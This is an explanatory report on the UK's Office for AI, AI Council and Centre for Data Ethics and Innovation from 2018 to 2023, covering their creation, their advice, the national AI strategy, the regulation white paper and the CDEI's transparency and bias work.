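# The UK's first AI governance bodies, 2018 to 2023: the Office for AI, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and the AI Council

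## What were the three bodies, and why did the government create them?

In 2018 the British government began setting up three bodies to work on artificial intelligence (AI). The Office for AI was a unit of civil servants that ran AI policy from day to day. The AI Council was a committee of unpaid outside experts who advised ministers. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) advised the government on the responsible use of data and AI, including where existing law might fall short. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS) shared responsibility for this work with the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). By early 2024 ministers had closed, absorbed or renamed all three.

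### The review and the Sector Deal

The plan grew out of an independent review of AI that the government announced in March 2017. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, and Jérôme Pesenti, then chief executive of the technology company BenevolentTech, led the review. Their report, *Growing the Artificial Intelligence Industry in the UK*, came out on 15 October 2017. The UK government (2017) presented it as advice on how to stay ahead of the competition and spread the use of AI across the economy. The report made proposals on institutions, skills and access to data, including one for an AI Council.

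Six weeks later the UK government (2017) launched its Industrial Strategy, a long-term plan to raise the country's productivity. It had four "Grand Challenges", fields in which ministers wanted Britain to lead: AI and data, the future of mobility, clean growth and the ageing society. The strategy also introduced "sector deals", partnerships between government and a single industry, and AI was among the first four industries to get one.

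The AI Sector Deal followed on 26 April 2018, with contributions from more than 50 companies and organisations. The UK government (2018) called it a £1 billion deal in its launch announcement. The full text, the UK government's *AI Sector Deal* (2018), gives a slightly lower total of up to £0.95 billion. Up to £603 million of this was newly allocated money from government, industry and universities, and up to £342 million, more than a third, came from existing budgets. The total excludes a further £250 million for connected and autonomous vehicles. The new money seems to have come about equally from government and the private sector, since the launch announcement put private investment at almost £300 million and new government research funding at more than £300 million.

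Much of the money went to research and training. The government listed £300 million for data science and AI through the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public funder. It put £93 million into robotics and AI for places that are dangerous to people, such as nuclear sites and deep mines, and industry committed another £69 million. Doctoral training got £100 million, towards a target of at least 1,000 government-supported PhD places at any one time by 2025. Up to £20 million was for AI in services such as law and insurance, and another £20 million was for technology firms with ideas for public services. The list also includes much broader programmes, among them £406 million for maths, digital and technical education and over £1 billion for 5G and fibre networks. The items add up to far more than £950 million, and it is hard to tell which of them make up the headline figure.

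The main aim was economic growth. Ministers cited an estimate by the consultancy PwC that AI could contribute £200 billion, or 10% of UK GDP, by 2030, and nearly every commitment in the deal concerns research, skills, data, investment or exports. The foreword, signed by Hall, Pesenti and the two secretaries of state, contains one sentence on ethics. It describes the CDEI as something the government was doing "in addition to this Sector Deal", although later pages list it among the deal's new institutions.

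The Office for AI would agree a plan and measures of success for each part of the deal, then report regularly to the AI Council, which would oversee delivery. Ministers would hold sessions to challenge the Office on its progress. All three bodies were due to exist, and the Council to have met, by the end of June 2018. But the CDEI got its board in November 2018, ministers named the Council's members in May 2019, and the Council first met on 9 September 2019, more than fourteen months late.

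The table compares the bodies as they stood once all three were running.

| | Office for AI | AI Council | CDEI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Civil service unit | Non-statutory expert committee | Non-statutory advisory committee with civil servants as staff |
| Parent department | BEIS and DCMS jointly | BEIS and DCMS, through the Office for AI | DCMS |
| Leadership | Civil servants, with Demis Hassabis as outside adviser | Tabitha Goldstaub, chair | Roger Taylor, chair, with a board |
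| Remit | Deliver the Sector Deal and coordinate AI policy across government | Advise ministers, bring industry and academia together, encourage responsible adoption | Anticipate risks and opportunities, articulate best practice, advise on action |
| What it could require of anyone | Nothing by law | A reply from departments at its next meeting | A government reply within six months to substantive recommendations |

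### The Office for AI and the AI Council

The Office for AI was the only one of the three bodies responsible for carrying out policy. BEIS and DCMS ran it jointly, which made sense in principle because BEIS was in charge of the Industrial Strategy and DCMS of digital policy. Its stated mission was to drive "responsible and innovative uptake" of AI by working with organisations and following up the review's recommendations on data, skills and adoption.

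The best-known person attached to the Office for AI was Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chief executive of the London AI company DeepMind, whom the Digital Secretary, Matt Hancock, confirmed as an adviser in June 2018. The government's announcement, *World-leading expert Demis Hassabis to advise new Government Office for Artificial Intelligence*, describes his role as "expert industry guidance" to help the country build skills and capability. Hassabis spoke of the part Britain could play in making the case for safe and ethical AI. DeepMind already belonged to Alphabet, Google's parent company, so the government was taking advice on AI policy from the head of a firm with a large stake in it.

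On the same day, Hancock named Tabitha Goldstaub as the AI Council's chair. She had co-founded CognitionX, an online platform that put companies in touch with AI experts. The government then called the Council an "industry body" for increasing growth in the sector. A year later it described the Council as an independent expert committee, and the members came from beyond industry as well as within it. The UK government's *Leading experts appointed to AI Council to supercharge the UK’s artificial intelligence*, published on 16 May 2019, lists 21 members besides Goldstaub. They included Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder of DeepMind; Chris Bishop, who ran Microsoft's research laboratory in Cambridge; Neil Lawrence, a professor at Sheffield and a director of machine learning at Amazon; and executives from Ocado and Mastercard. Many of the others were university researchers, the heads of the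 Alan Turing Institute (the national institute for data science and AI) and of the main public research funder, and people from the BBC and the Royal Society. Marc Warner, chief executive of the AI consultancy Faculty, also joined. Faculty had recently worked with the government on a review of how the public sector could use AI, according to the government's progress paper *AI Sector Deal* (2019).

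Under the AI Council's terms of reference, which both secretaries of state approved, members served in a personal and voluntary capacity and did not represent their employers. The chair and the secretaries of state invited members for terms of up to three years, and members would not normally serve more than two terms. The Council was to meet quarterly, and members were expected to give about two days a quarter. Ministers from each department had to attend at least once a year. Minutes would be public, but views would not be attributed to anyone by name.

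The terms gave the Council some leverage by requiring the relevant department to respond to each recommendation at the following meeting. With quarterly meetings, that should have meant an answer in about three months, faster than most committees that advise government can expect. But ministers had approved the terms and could revise them, and a department could comply by rejecting the recommendation. The terms also do not mention overseeing the Sector Deal, the task the government had given the Council a year earlier. The Council's remaining functions were advice, dialogue, looking ahead to new technologies, and work on public perception.

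The Council also relied heavily on the unit it advised. Civil servants from the Office for AI arranged its meetings, wrote the minutes, coordinated its papers and advised it on its annual priorities. There was probably no other practical way to work with volunteers who had two days a quarter to spare. But it meant that officials with a programme to deliver helped choose what their outside advisers looked at.

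At the first meeting, according to the minutes of the AI Council (2019), members chose data, skills, and "narrative and perception" as their themes, with health as the field that would connect them. The last theme meant making public conversation about AI less extreme and more balanced. The UK government's *AI Council* page describes the purpose more bluntly as tackling negative perceptions to raise confidence in the technology among businesses and the public. Ethics did not get its own theme, although the May announcement had listed it with data as an early topic. The minutes instead record that the Council should look to work with the CDEI when promoting AI ethics to the public.

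### The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation

The CDEI had different origins. The Conservative Party's 2017 manifesto included a commitment on data ethics, and the Chancellor promised money for a centre in that year's autumn Budget. In June 2017, the British Academy and the Royal Society, the national academies for the humanities and the sciences, had called for a body to oversee the whole system of rules on data. The Royal Statistical Society and MPs on the Science and Technology Committee had made similar calls.

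In June 2018 ministers sought comments on their design for the CDEI in the UK government's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Consultation* (2018). They justified the new body by citing concerns about algorithms that manipulate what people buy or read, software that rejects job applications without explanation, automated tools that reproduce unfairness in criminal justice, and a few large companies with vast stores of data. They also made an economic argument that businesses would hold back from useful innovation if people lost confidence in how organisations used data, while clear ethical guidelines would build trust and so bring investment. On this view, the CDEI served the same purpose as the Sector Deal by different means.

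The government proposed three functions for the CDEI. It would analyse and anticipate risks and opportunities, including by reviewing existing regulation for gaps; agree and articulate best practice, such as standards and codes of conduct; and advise ministers on where they needed to act. It would not regulate, because ministers reasoned that Britain already had regulators for the sectors and activities that AI affected, and that any new powers should probably go to them. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, welcomed this position in its response (ICO, 2018).

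The consultation ran for 12 weeks and drew 104 responses, according to the law firm Wiggin's summary, *Government publishes response to its consultation on the creation of a Centre*. Most respondents supported the idea, but they disagreed about the balance between ethics and innovation. The UK government's official response of 20 November, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018), records that some businesses thought the plans focused too much on ethics and too little on innovation. Charities, campaign groups and academics worried instead that a body with close links to industry might be unable to challenge unethical practice.

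Ministers answered that ethics and innovation supported each other, but conceded that the CDEI should be mindful of conflicts of interest. This did not really answer the charities' objection, which was about the body's position more than its principles. In a joint response, the British Academy and Royal Society supported the double focus but said the two aims were sometimes in tension. They also agreed with withholding regulatory powers, because organisations might be less willing to engage with a regulator. They suggested that if regulators ignored the CDEI's advice, the government could require them to consult it and take account of its findings.

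The government described its changes after the consultation as limited. Some of them strengthened the CDEI. Ministers promised to respond to its recommendations within six months, having first offered to do so once a year, and to lay its annual report before Parliament. Other changes narrowed its remit. The draft terms of reference had included setting high-level ethical principles for the use of data and AI, and working on legal frameworks for their ethical use. The final version dropped the principles and limited the work on frameworks to data sharing. Under both versions, the CDEI had to consider how its advice would affect Britain's attractiveness to investors.

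The CDEI's independence was limited. It began as an advisory committee of DCMS, staffed by the department's civil servants, and its chair had to agree each year's work programme with the Digital Secretary. Ministers promised to make it a statutory body later, with its existence and powers set by Act of Parliament. They had suggested that such a body might need a power to request information from businesses and public bodies. Roger Taylor, the first chair, led a board as broad as the government had wanted. Minutes from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (2019) show that by September 2019 it included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the fertility scientist Robert Winston and a bishop, Steven Croft.

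### Three advisers, no regulator

None of the three bodies could make rules, demand documents, inspect AI systems or fine companies. Where those powers existed, they stayed with regulators such as the Information Commissioner. This was a coherent choice for a government that wanted to attract AI firms and thought its existing regulators adequate. It meant the new bodies depended on ministers being willing to listen, and on a clear division of labour among themselves.

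Respondents to the consultation doubted that the division of roles was clear. Some described the field as already crowded, and many asked the CDEI to work out its role alongside the Office for AI and the AI Council. In its *Response to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media & Sport’s consultation* (2018), the Academy of Medical Sciences warned that without a distinct remit the roles of different organisations would blur, causing confusion and duplicated effort. The government responded by asking the CDEI to explain, in a strategy due by spring 2019, how it would work with the other two bodies.

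There were grounds for the worry. The Hall-Pesenti review had proposed data trusts, legal arrangements in which an independent steward looks after data that several organisations want to share. In 2018, Computer Weekly reported, the government said that all three bodies would work together to create them. The consultation paper had separately committed the CDEI to developing data-sharing frameworks, and in September 2019 the AI Council chose data as a theme and discussed data trusts again. The CDEI and the Council also both had instructions to look out for new AI technologies. Two people, Dame Patricia Hodgson and Kriti Sharma, sat on both bodies, which may have helped them keep track of each other's work. But minutes from September 2020 show that Council members were still asking the minister, John Whittingdale, about "the ongoing role of CDEI" (AI Council, 2020).

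## What did the AI Council and the Office for AI change in policy?

The Office for AI's first task was to deliver the Sector Deal. Most of the firm numbers in the UK government's list of results, *Achievements under the AI Sector Deal* (May 2021), concern training. The money for doctoral training was going to 16 new centres at universities across the country. The Turing AI Fellowships had £46 million to attract and keep leading researchers. Eighteen organisations, including DeepMind, Cisco and Welsh Water, had paid for master's places or work placements. Universities would also offer up to 2,500 places on master's conversion courses, which retrain graduates in AI and data science, and the government would fund up to 1,000 scholarships for them.

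The list introduces all of this with the words "we announced". It does not give the number of students who had started or finished, or the amount spent from the original £950 million. The best evidence is for the conversion courses. The UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) puts enrolment in the first year at more than 1,200, nearly half the planned places. Over 40% of the students were women, a quarter were Black, and 70% were on courses outside London and the South East. About 22% (some 260 people) held scholarships, which the government had created to bring in under-represented groups. Admissions data that officials gave the UK AI Council (2020) suggest that this worked, since 76% of holders were women, 45% were Black and 24% were disabled.

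Outside training, the results were smaller and more scattered. The government helped pay for three pilots of data trusts, on the illegal wildlife trade, food waste and public services in Greenwich, but did not report that any had become permanent. Officials published guidance for public bodies on using and buying AI. A growth programme took in 29 AI firms in its first year and 32 in its second. Britain also became a founding member of the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that sponsors expert work on the responsible use of AI. By September 2021 the AI Council was discussing its future on the basis that the Deal's commitments were complete, according to its *Minutes of the previous meeting* (2021).

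### The AI Roadmap

The Council's main product was its *AI Roadmap*, published on 6 January 2021. The Council's 20 members prepared it through more than 50 meetings with people who worked in or on AI, and drew on the views of over 100 outside experts. The experts included the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, the government's Chief Scientific Adviser Patrick Vallance, the CDEI's chair Roger Taylor, and Demis Hassabis.

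The Roadmap recommended that the government "double down" on its recent investment in AI because other countries were spending heavily. Germany had committed €3.1 billion up to 2025 and France €1.5 billion up to 2022. The Roadmap also recommended that the government prepare for disruption by planning 10 to 50 years ahead and including ethics, security and social effects in those plans. The Council gave more weight to investment. It wrote that in most areas the country needed to build on what already worked, and that it was proposing new directions in only a few.

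The Council grouped its 16 recommendations under four pillars. For research, it recommended more public money, a stronger Alan Turing Institute, and the inclusion of AI in the government's "moonshots", high-risk programmes that each pursue one ambitious goal. A moonshot might try to make AI systems explainable, or use AI to find better materials for storing energy.

On skills, the AI Council asked for a ten-year programme of fellowships, PhDs, master's courses and apprenticeships. It estimated that unmet demand justified five to ten times as many places as the Hall-Pesenti review had proposed. It wanted every child to leave school with a basic sense of how AI works, and an online academy to offer teachers and adults reliable material. It also wanted the government to track diversity in the field closely, so that money could be directed where diversity was lacking.

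The pillar on data, infrastructure and public trust contained most of the ideas about governance. The Council asked for safer and easier access to data, British leadership on standards, and ways for the public to examine and influence automated decisions. The six recommendations in the last pillar, adoption, covered help for companies buying AI and for start-ups selling it, better purchasing by public bodies, and the use of AI in healthcare and defence and to cut carbon emissions.

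None of the 16 recommendations came with a cost estimate or a deadline. The Council said the Roadmap was neither a draft strategy nor an instruction manual, and left a national strategy to set priorities. That was reasonable for a committee of part-time volunteers, but it let ministers agree with nearly everything in the Roadmap without committing to much.

### The national strategy

Ministers accepted the Council's central request, for a national AI strategy, within about two months. In March 2021 the Digital Secretary, Oliver Dowden, announced that the government would publish one that year. The UK government's *New strategy to unleash the transformational power of Artificial Intelligence* quotes Tabitha Goldstaub, who was "thrilled" that ministers had taken up the Roadmap's key recommendation. The strategy came out on 22 September, according to *The UK’s National AI Strategy* by the law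 firm A&O Shearman.

The Council clearly influenced the text. The government thanked it for its central role in gathering evidence, and the chapter on skills used a survey the Council had run with the Turing Institute. In that survey, 81% of respondents saw significant barriers to recruiting and keeping top AI talent, and only 18% thought enough training was available for the existing workforce.

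The strategy might have happened without the Roadmap. In December 2020 the Business Secretary, Alok Sharma, was already describing a new Industrial Strategy to the Council, and officials spoke of a range of strategy work across government. The Sector Deal was also ending and needed a successor. The Office for AI, which ran the Council's secretariat, had good reason to welcome a recommendation that gave it a new programme to write. The Roadmap probably shaped and brought forward a plan that the government was already inclined to make.

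The strategy set out a ten-year vision with three aims: to invest in the people, data, computing power and finance that AI needs; to spread its use to every sector and region; and to govern it well. Unlike the Roadmap, it gave its actions a rough timetable, with some due in three months, some in six and the rest in a year or more. Ministers also promised to "renew and strengthen" the role of the AI Council, but they closed it less than two years later.

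The government expanded skills training, as the Council wanted, but by much less than the five- to tenfold increase in the number of places that the Council had called for. The UK government's *National AI Strategy - AI Action Plan* (2022) lists up to 2,000 more scholarships for conversion courses, £117 million for doctoral centres and money to double the number of the most senior Turing fellows. The strategy's list of key actions does not include an online academy. Ministers relied on the existing National Centre for Computing Education for schools and on short "bootcamp" courses for adults.

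The government was also slow to measure progress. In the strategy, it promised detailed and measurable plans before the end of 2021. But the action plan did not appear until July 2022, and in it ministers were still "committed to developing appropriate metrics".

### The Turing Institute and the data bill

The Council wanted to turn the Alan Turing Institute into a "truly national institute" with assured, long-term public funding. It admired the Institute's work but thought that the original membership model shut out excellent research teams elsewhere in the country, even if unintentionally. It suggested that the Institute could become the headquarters of a network of regional centres, which would also train local workers. Sir Adrian Smith, the Institute's chief executive, sat on the Council, so he had a direct interest in this recommendation.

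The government largely accepted the design. In the strategy, it planned a set of research networks around the country with the Institute as their hub. By July 2022 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council was increasing its investment so that the Institute could connect and coordinate the new research hubs. One of the funder's officials briefed the AI Council on this in September (UK AI Council, 2022), but neither the action plan nor the minutes give an amount or a number of years. By late 2022 the Institute had a wider national role and the prospect of more money, but there was no clear sign of the long-term guarantee the AI Council had asked for.

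The Roadmap's most radical idea, a Public Interest Data Bill, was not among its 16 recommendations. The Council suggested the bill in the chapter on data, as one way to make the users of automated systems more accountable. It argued that technology companies profit from data about people collectively, while the law mostly protects people individually, through rights such as consent. Someone who refuses to share their own data can still be harmed by a system trained on other people's.

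The bill would have combined transparency about automated decisions, a right for the public to give meaningful input, and enforceable sanctions. Transparency meant disclosing an algorithm's purpose and training data, as well as examining its effects.

Parliament never passed such a law, but the government took up part of the transparency idea for the public sector. In 2021 it consulted on making disclosure compulsory there, and that November it published, without a new Act, the template that became the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. When it introduced the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill in July 2022, it had other priorities. Ministers promoted the bill as a way to raise data protection standards, fine nuisance callers more heavily and cut paperwork.

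Later legislation partly moved away from the Council's proposal. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed some of the limits on automated decision-making, as the law firm HSF Kramer explains. In January 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office said it would publish a statutory code, according to *Part 1* by the law firm RPC. When the Council wrote its Roadmap, data protection law already contained some rules on automated decisions, and the Commissioner could fine organisations for breaking them. But these rules mainly protected individuals, and the Council considered those protections incomplete. The most original part of the proposal, a general right of public input, seems not to have been adopted.

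### Regulation without a new law

The Council had also suggested that an independent body recommend the next steps in governing AI. Ministers gave the job to the Office for AI, and this became its most important work.

Since 2018 the government had held that a general AI law would be inappropriate and that existing regulators knew their own sectors best. The strategy gave several reasons for this view. Harms from AI are often familiar harms in a new form, such as discrimination in hiring. The uses of AI vary so much that someone has to settle the details case by case under any law. A regulator can respond to a specific problem faster than the government can agree rules that suit every sector. The effects of AI are also often hard to separate from those of other technology.

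But the strategy also listed drawbacks of the sector-based system. Regulators might make contradictory demands, or leave gaps where nobody was clearly responsible. Data protection law could dominate AI regulation even though many of AI's risks don't involve personal data. The Office for AI would therefore consider removing some existing rules, keeping the sector-based system, or adding principles or rules that applied across sectors. It was to publish its conclusions in a white paper, a formal statement of government policy, in early 2022.

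What appeared in July 2022 was a shorter policy paper, DCMS's *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022). It proposed six principles for everyone who develops or uses AI:

- AI should be safe.
- It should be technically secure and work as its designers intended.
- It should be appropriately transparent and explainable.
- It should take account of fairness.
- An identifiable person or company should be legally responsible for it.
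- People should have a way to challenge its results.

The principles would have no legal force of their own. Each regulator would decide what a principle such as fairness meant in its sector, where it mattered, and what, if anything, companies had to do about it. Ministers asked regulators to concentrate on real and identifiable risks and to try guidance or voluntary measures first. Unlike the European Union, which had proposed a single legal definition of AI, ministers declined to set one. Instead they pointed to two features that make AI hard to regulate. AI systems are adaptive, meaning they learn from data in ways that can be difficult to explain, and autonomous, meaning they can act without a person's continuing control.

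DCMS illustrated the plan with the example of a start-up that automates customer service and wants to offer legal, financial and perhaps medical advice. Such a company may decide not to expand because it cannot tell how much it would cost to comply with the rules in each field. Under the proposals, regulators would coordinate their guidance so that the company could know its obligations in advance. The benefit to the company depends almost entirely on how well the regulators coordinate.

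DCMS acknowledged that not all the regulators were ready. The Information Commissioner could fine companies that broke data protection law, for example, but the Equality and Human Rights Commission could not fine those that broke equality law. Some regulators lacked staff with the right skills, and DCMS suggested they might share experts or borrow them from universities and industry. It saw no need for legislation at that stage but did not rule it out. The gaps in powers and skills were a serious weakness in the plan, because a regulator that cannot enforce a principle, or cannot check whether a company has followed it, can do little more than give advice.

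The AI Council discussed the proposals on 27 September 2022, the day after the government's call for views closed. Officials reported that outside groups broadly welcomed the proposals but asked how regulators would coordinate and how a framework without legal force would have the desired effect. Council members supported the approach and wanted more clarity on how to measure risk. They stressed that regulators needed the right powers, tools and capabilities, perhaps including new techniques. In a separate discussion of a Turing Institute report on regulators' readiness for AI, they said the government must make sure regulators had the expertise they needed.

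The UK government's white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, reached Parliament on 29 March 2023, about a year later than first planned. By then the Office for AI belonged to the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The white paper reduced the six principles to five, mainly by merging safety with security, as the list in Nemko Digital's *AI Regulation a Pro-Innovation Approach* shows. Ministers kept their central choice, planning neither a new AI law nor a new regulator. Inside Privacy's *UK Government Adopts a Pro-Innovation Approach to AI Regulation* contrasts this with the EU's approach.

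The UK government made two concessions to the critics. It proposed a central function to coordinate, oversee and evaluate the framework, which addressed the worry about coordination. It also expected that regulators might later need a legal duty to have "due regard" to the principles. Such a duty would have made regulators consider the principles, but would not by itself have given them stronger powers or more skilled staff.

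On 26 April 2023, the UK AI Council (2023) discussed coordination and the central function with the new AI minister, Viscount Camrose, who thanked members for their input into the white paper. Members suggested learning from how the government had set out to monitor its data strategy, and emphasised public trust and a framework detailed enough to be useful in practice. The minutes contain nothing about regulators' powers or skills. Members may have felt that the white paper had addressed their concerns, but the minutes are too brief to tell.

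In February 2024 ministers decided not to impose the legal duty for the time being and asked a number of regulators to publish their plans for AI by 30 April, according to Haynes Boone's *Publication of UK Government's Response to 2023 White Paper on AI Regulation*. In late 2026 Britain still relies on its existing regulators, and the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, has rejected a national AI law, saying it could cut the country off from the newest models, Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. But in October the government proposed adding a clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies and test their systems, according to Smith (2026) in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*.

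## What did the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation do, and why did it never become independent?

The CDEI did its most ambitious advisory work in its first two years. In the October 2018 Budget, the Chancellor asked it to study how companies use data to shape what people see online, and how algorithms can make biased decisions. Its chair, Roger Taylor, told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that it had £2.5 million to spend in its first year (*Oral evidence*, 2019).

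### Online targeting

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) published *Online targeting* on 4 February 2020. It covered personalised adverts and recommendation systems, the software that chooses posts, videos and search results for each user. The CDEI called for evidence, looked at the work of eight regulators, interviewed the platforms, held public workshops and ran a survey.

Most people in the workshops liked the convenience of targeting, but in the survey, approval depended on who was doing it. While 82% accepted the NHS targeting people for a flu jab, only 19% accepted a gambling company targeting likely gamblers. Only 36% felt they had meaningful control. Some workshop participants could not change their settings on major platforms when asked to. People preferred an independent regulator to self-regulation by 61% to 17%.

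The CDEI concluded that existing regulators could not hold the platforms to account, partly because the platforms held most of the evidence about their own effects. It wanted the government's planned online harms regulator to write a code of practice, demand information from platforms, and make them give independent auditors and researchers access to their data. Platforms would also have to keep public archives of adverts for politics, jobs, credit, housing and age-restricted products. The CDEI did not propose banning any kind of targeting.

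Ministers had promised to answer substantive recommendations within six months, but they took 17. Their reply, the UK government's *Appendix B* (2021), relied mainly on the draft Online Safety Bill, which would require platforms to assess and reduce the risks from their recommendation algorithms. Ofcom, the communications regulator, could fine them up to £18 million or 10% of global turnover, whichever was higher. This was close to the CDEI's central proposal.

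Ministers did not fully adopt some of the CDEI's other proposals. The CDEI had wanted the new rules to cover advertising, but ministers left that to a separate review. Ofcom would report on how much access researchers had to platforms' data, but it would not yet have the power to require platforms to provide access. Ministers welcomed the archives of political adverts that some platforms had set up voluntarily, but did not propose making them compulsory.

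It is hard to say how much the CDEI contributed to the bill. The government was already planning an online harms regulator, and the CDEI shared its evidence with officials while they were developing the policy. The review probably had more influence on how the bill dealt with algorithms than on the decision to introduce it.

### Biased decisions

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Review into bias in algorithmic decision-making* (2020) followed in November and covered recruitment, financial services, policing and local government. The CDEI found good evidence that algorithms could reproduce human bias, but much less on whether they were more or less biased than the people who previously made the decisions. It therefore recommended examining the whole process, including human decisions, and using data to expose unfairness that had gone unnoticed.

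The four sectors had different problems. Recruiters were adopting new software quickly without clearly understanding how to use it fairly. Banks wanted to test their credit scoring for bias but disagreed about whether to collect the data this requires, on characteristics such as ethnicity. Police forces used very few of these tools, and no national body had the power and resources to take charge. Councils' predictions could be especially inaccurate for minority groups when their data covered only a few people from those groups.

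The Centre's *CDEI proposes a roadmap to tackle algorithmic bias* recommended, most importantly, that all public bodies be required to disclose the algorithms behind significant decisions about individuals. It also asked for guidance on equality law, because some ways of correcting bias risk becoming illegal positive discrimination. It aimed to correct the mistaken belief that data protection law forbids organisations from collecting data to detect discrimination.

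The subject had already become front-page news in August 2020, when ministers abandoned school exam grades set with an algorithm from Ofqual, the exams regulator. Taylor also chaired Ofqual, which was awkward for the head of the government's adviser on fair algorithms. The CDEI's polling suggests that the affair did limited damage to public opinion of algorithms. Among people who knew that organisations used algorithms in decisions about them, the share who objected in principle even to a "fair and accurate" one rose from 19% to 23%.

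In the Institute for the Future of Work's *Reviewing bias is welcome* (2020), one of the review's three independent advisers welcomed many of the report's conclusions but wrote that it "does not go far enough". The adviser objected to the word "bias" in the terms of reference because people mainly associate it with individual prejudice. The adviser thought it essential to stop algorithms from amplifying historic inequalities.

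The UK government replied seven months later, in *Appendix A* (2021). It replaced the mandatory duty with a pilot of ways to make algorithms more transparent. The Equality and Human Rights Commission was drafting guidance for public bodies, and the Department for Education had asked the CDEI to write guidance for councils on using data in children's social care. A working group of 32 regulators and other organisations would discuss how to act on the recommendations.

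### Ranking risks and building a market for checks

The CDEI also had to look ahead, and for its *CDEI AI Barometer* (2020) it listed risks and opportunities over the next three years in criminal justice, finance, health and social care, digital media, and energy. It then surveyed more than 100 experts, showing them two risks at a time and asking which was more likely or would have more impact. Many such comparisons can be combined into a ranking, and each is easier than scoring dozens of risks on a scale. The experts then discussed the results in workshops.

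In the Barometer, biased algorithms, unexplainable systems and under-resourced regulators came up in most sectors. In health, experts worried about misinformation. In energy, one of the main risks was that companies and officials would use data too little and miss chances to cut carbon emissions or fuel poverty. The CDEI thought public distrust was the most basic barrier. The Barometer was a useful guide to informed people's worries, but it did not measure how often harm occurred, and its three-year horizon kept it close to existing uses of AI. The CDEI's *AI Barometer 2021* (2021) added the recruitment, education and transport sectors.

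From 2021 the CDEI put more effort into AI assurance, which means testing, auditing and certifying AI systems so that others can judge whether to trust them. The CDEI's paper *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021) compared this with financial audits and food labels, since buyers need reliable evidence about a product in a form they can understand. The CDEI wanted Britain to have an effective market for such services by December 2026. Its model was the country's cyber security industry, which employed 43,000 full-time workers in 2019.

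The CDEI named six things the market needed: customers who ask for evidence, firms that can supply it, common standards, a way of "checking the checkers", regulators who set requirements that auditors can test, and independent researchers with access to AI systems. It admitted that demand was limited and came mostly from companies worried about their reputations. This was a serious weakness because the UK was not planning an AI law, and a company with a poor system has little reason to pay someone to expose it unless customers or regulators insist.

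The CDEI also started a regular survey of public attitudes in December 2021. The CDEI's *Public attitudes to data and AI* describes interviews with 4,000 people, plus 200 with adults who make little or no use of digital technology. UKAuthority's *Survey shows most people neutral on impacts of AI* reports that 14% expected AI to be good for society, 25% expected it to be bad and 58% were neutral. *DSIT survey on public's attitudes to AI reveals 'fears and concerns'* (Trendall, 2024) reports that by the end of 2024 the study described public perceptions as "dominated by concerns".

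### How a public body records an algorithm

The bias review's proposal for a disclosure duty led to the CDEI's best-known tool, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS). The CDEI developed it with the Central Digital and Data Office, then the government's central unit for digital policy, which introduced it in the Central Digital and Data Office's *What is our new Algorithmic Transparency Standard?* (2021). Suppose a department is building software to pick out benefit claims for closer checking. It would complete a record like this:

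1. The department decides whether the software counts. The UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* covers tools that use complex algorithms and have a significant influence on decisions with public impact. Software that decides whose claim gets extra checks would probably qualify.
2. It puts an official in charge and starts the record during development, as UKAuthority's *CDDO and CDEI update algorithmic transparency standard* explains. It need not publish anything if the software never reaches a pilot or live use.
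3. It fills in Tier 1, a single summary sheet in simple language for the general public. According to the UK government's *Algorithmic transparency template*, the department must then complete Tier 2, which has eight more sheets for readers such as journalists, researchers and campaigners.
4. In the part on data, it describes the old claims that it used to develop the model separately from the live claims that the software now processes.
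5. It works out what sensitive information to leave out, emails the template to the ATRS team for publication, and keeps the record up to date.

Officials who start early may notice that a tool is badly designed before they use it on anyone. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* points out that a published record can also answer questions that the department would otherwise get as freedom of information requests.

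The standard was voluntary at first, and few departments seem to have used it much. In 2023 a member of the CDEI's advisory board told The Record (*British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers*) that central government had not adopted it extensively. The member was "surprised and disappointed" that ministers had not promoted it in their AI white paper.

Ministers announced on 6 February 2024 that they would make the standard a requirement for central government. They published the detailed scope and exemptions in a policy paper on 17 December (UK government, 2024). The requirement was a government rule, not an Act of Parliament, and a department could meet the commitment by showing how it planned to publish a record. The bias review had proposed a requirement for the whole public sector, but this one left out local councils and police forces, both of which the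 review had studied.

More than a year after the announcement, officials were still working on publishing all the required records, according to the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). They had also revised the template to suit large language models and off-the-shelf software. In the following year, they planned to extend the standard to more public bodies and assess whether existing records were achieving their original purpose.

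### The promise of independence

In November 2018 the government was firmly committed to putting the CDEI on a statutory footing. Ministers called this the most effective way to secure its long-term credibility and accountability. They described the first phase as an interim period for finding out what functions and powers the permanent body would need. Many respondents to the consultation also wanted a trial period first.

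In February 2019 Taylor told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that Parliament had little time for new laws and that he hoped to address the CDEI's legal status early in 2020. He agreed that the law should protect an independent adviser's independence, but did not think this would make "the blindest bit of difference" in practice. The CDEI could only advise, and its board intended to do that independently whatever its status. He said the CDEI would not hesitate to criticise ministers if they ignored a recommendation.

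The two reviews partly support Taylor's view, since a committee inside DCMS had recommended tougher regulation of powerful companies and a mandatory duty on the government itself. But an Act would also have made it harder for ministers to change the CDEI's job or remove its board, and board members could not prevent either by behaving well.

By July 2021 the CDEI had new themes. The UK government's *Letter from Secretary of State to Roger Taylor* (2021), in which Oliver Dowden thanked Taylor for his leadership, listed them as data sharing, responsible innovation in the public sector, and AI assurance. On 10 September John Whittingdale, the minister for data, announced that the government was "not planning" to give the CDEI a statutory footing "at this time". The CDEI would also no longer have to report to Parliament separately from DCMS.

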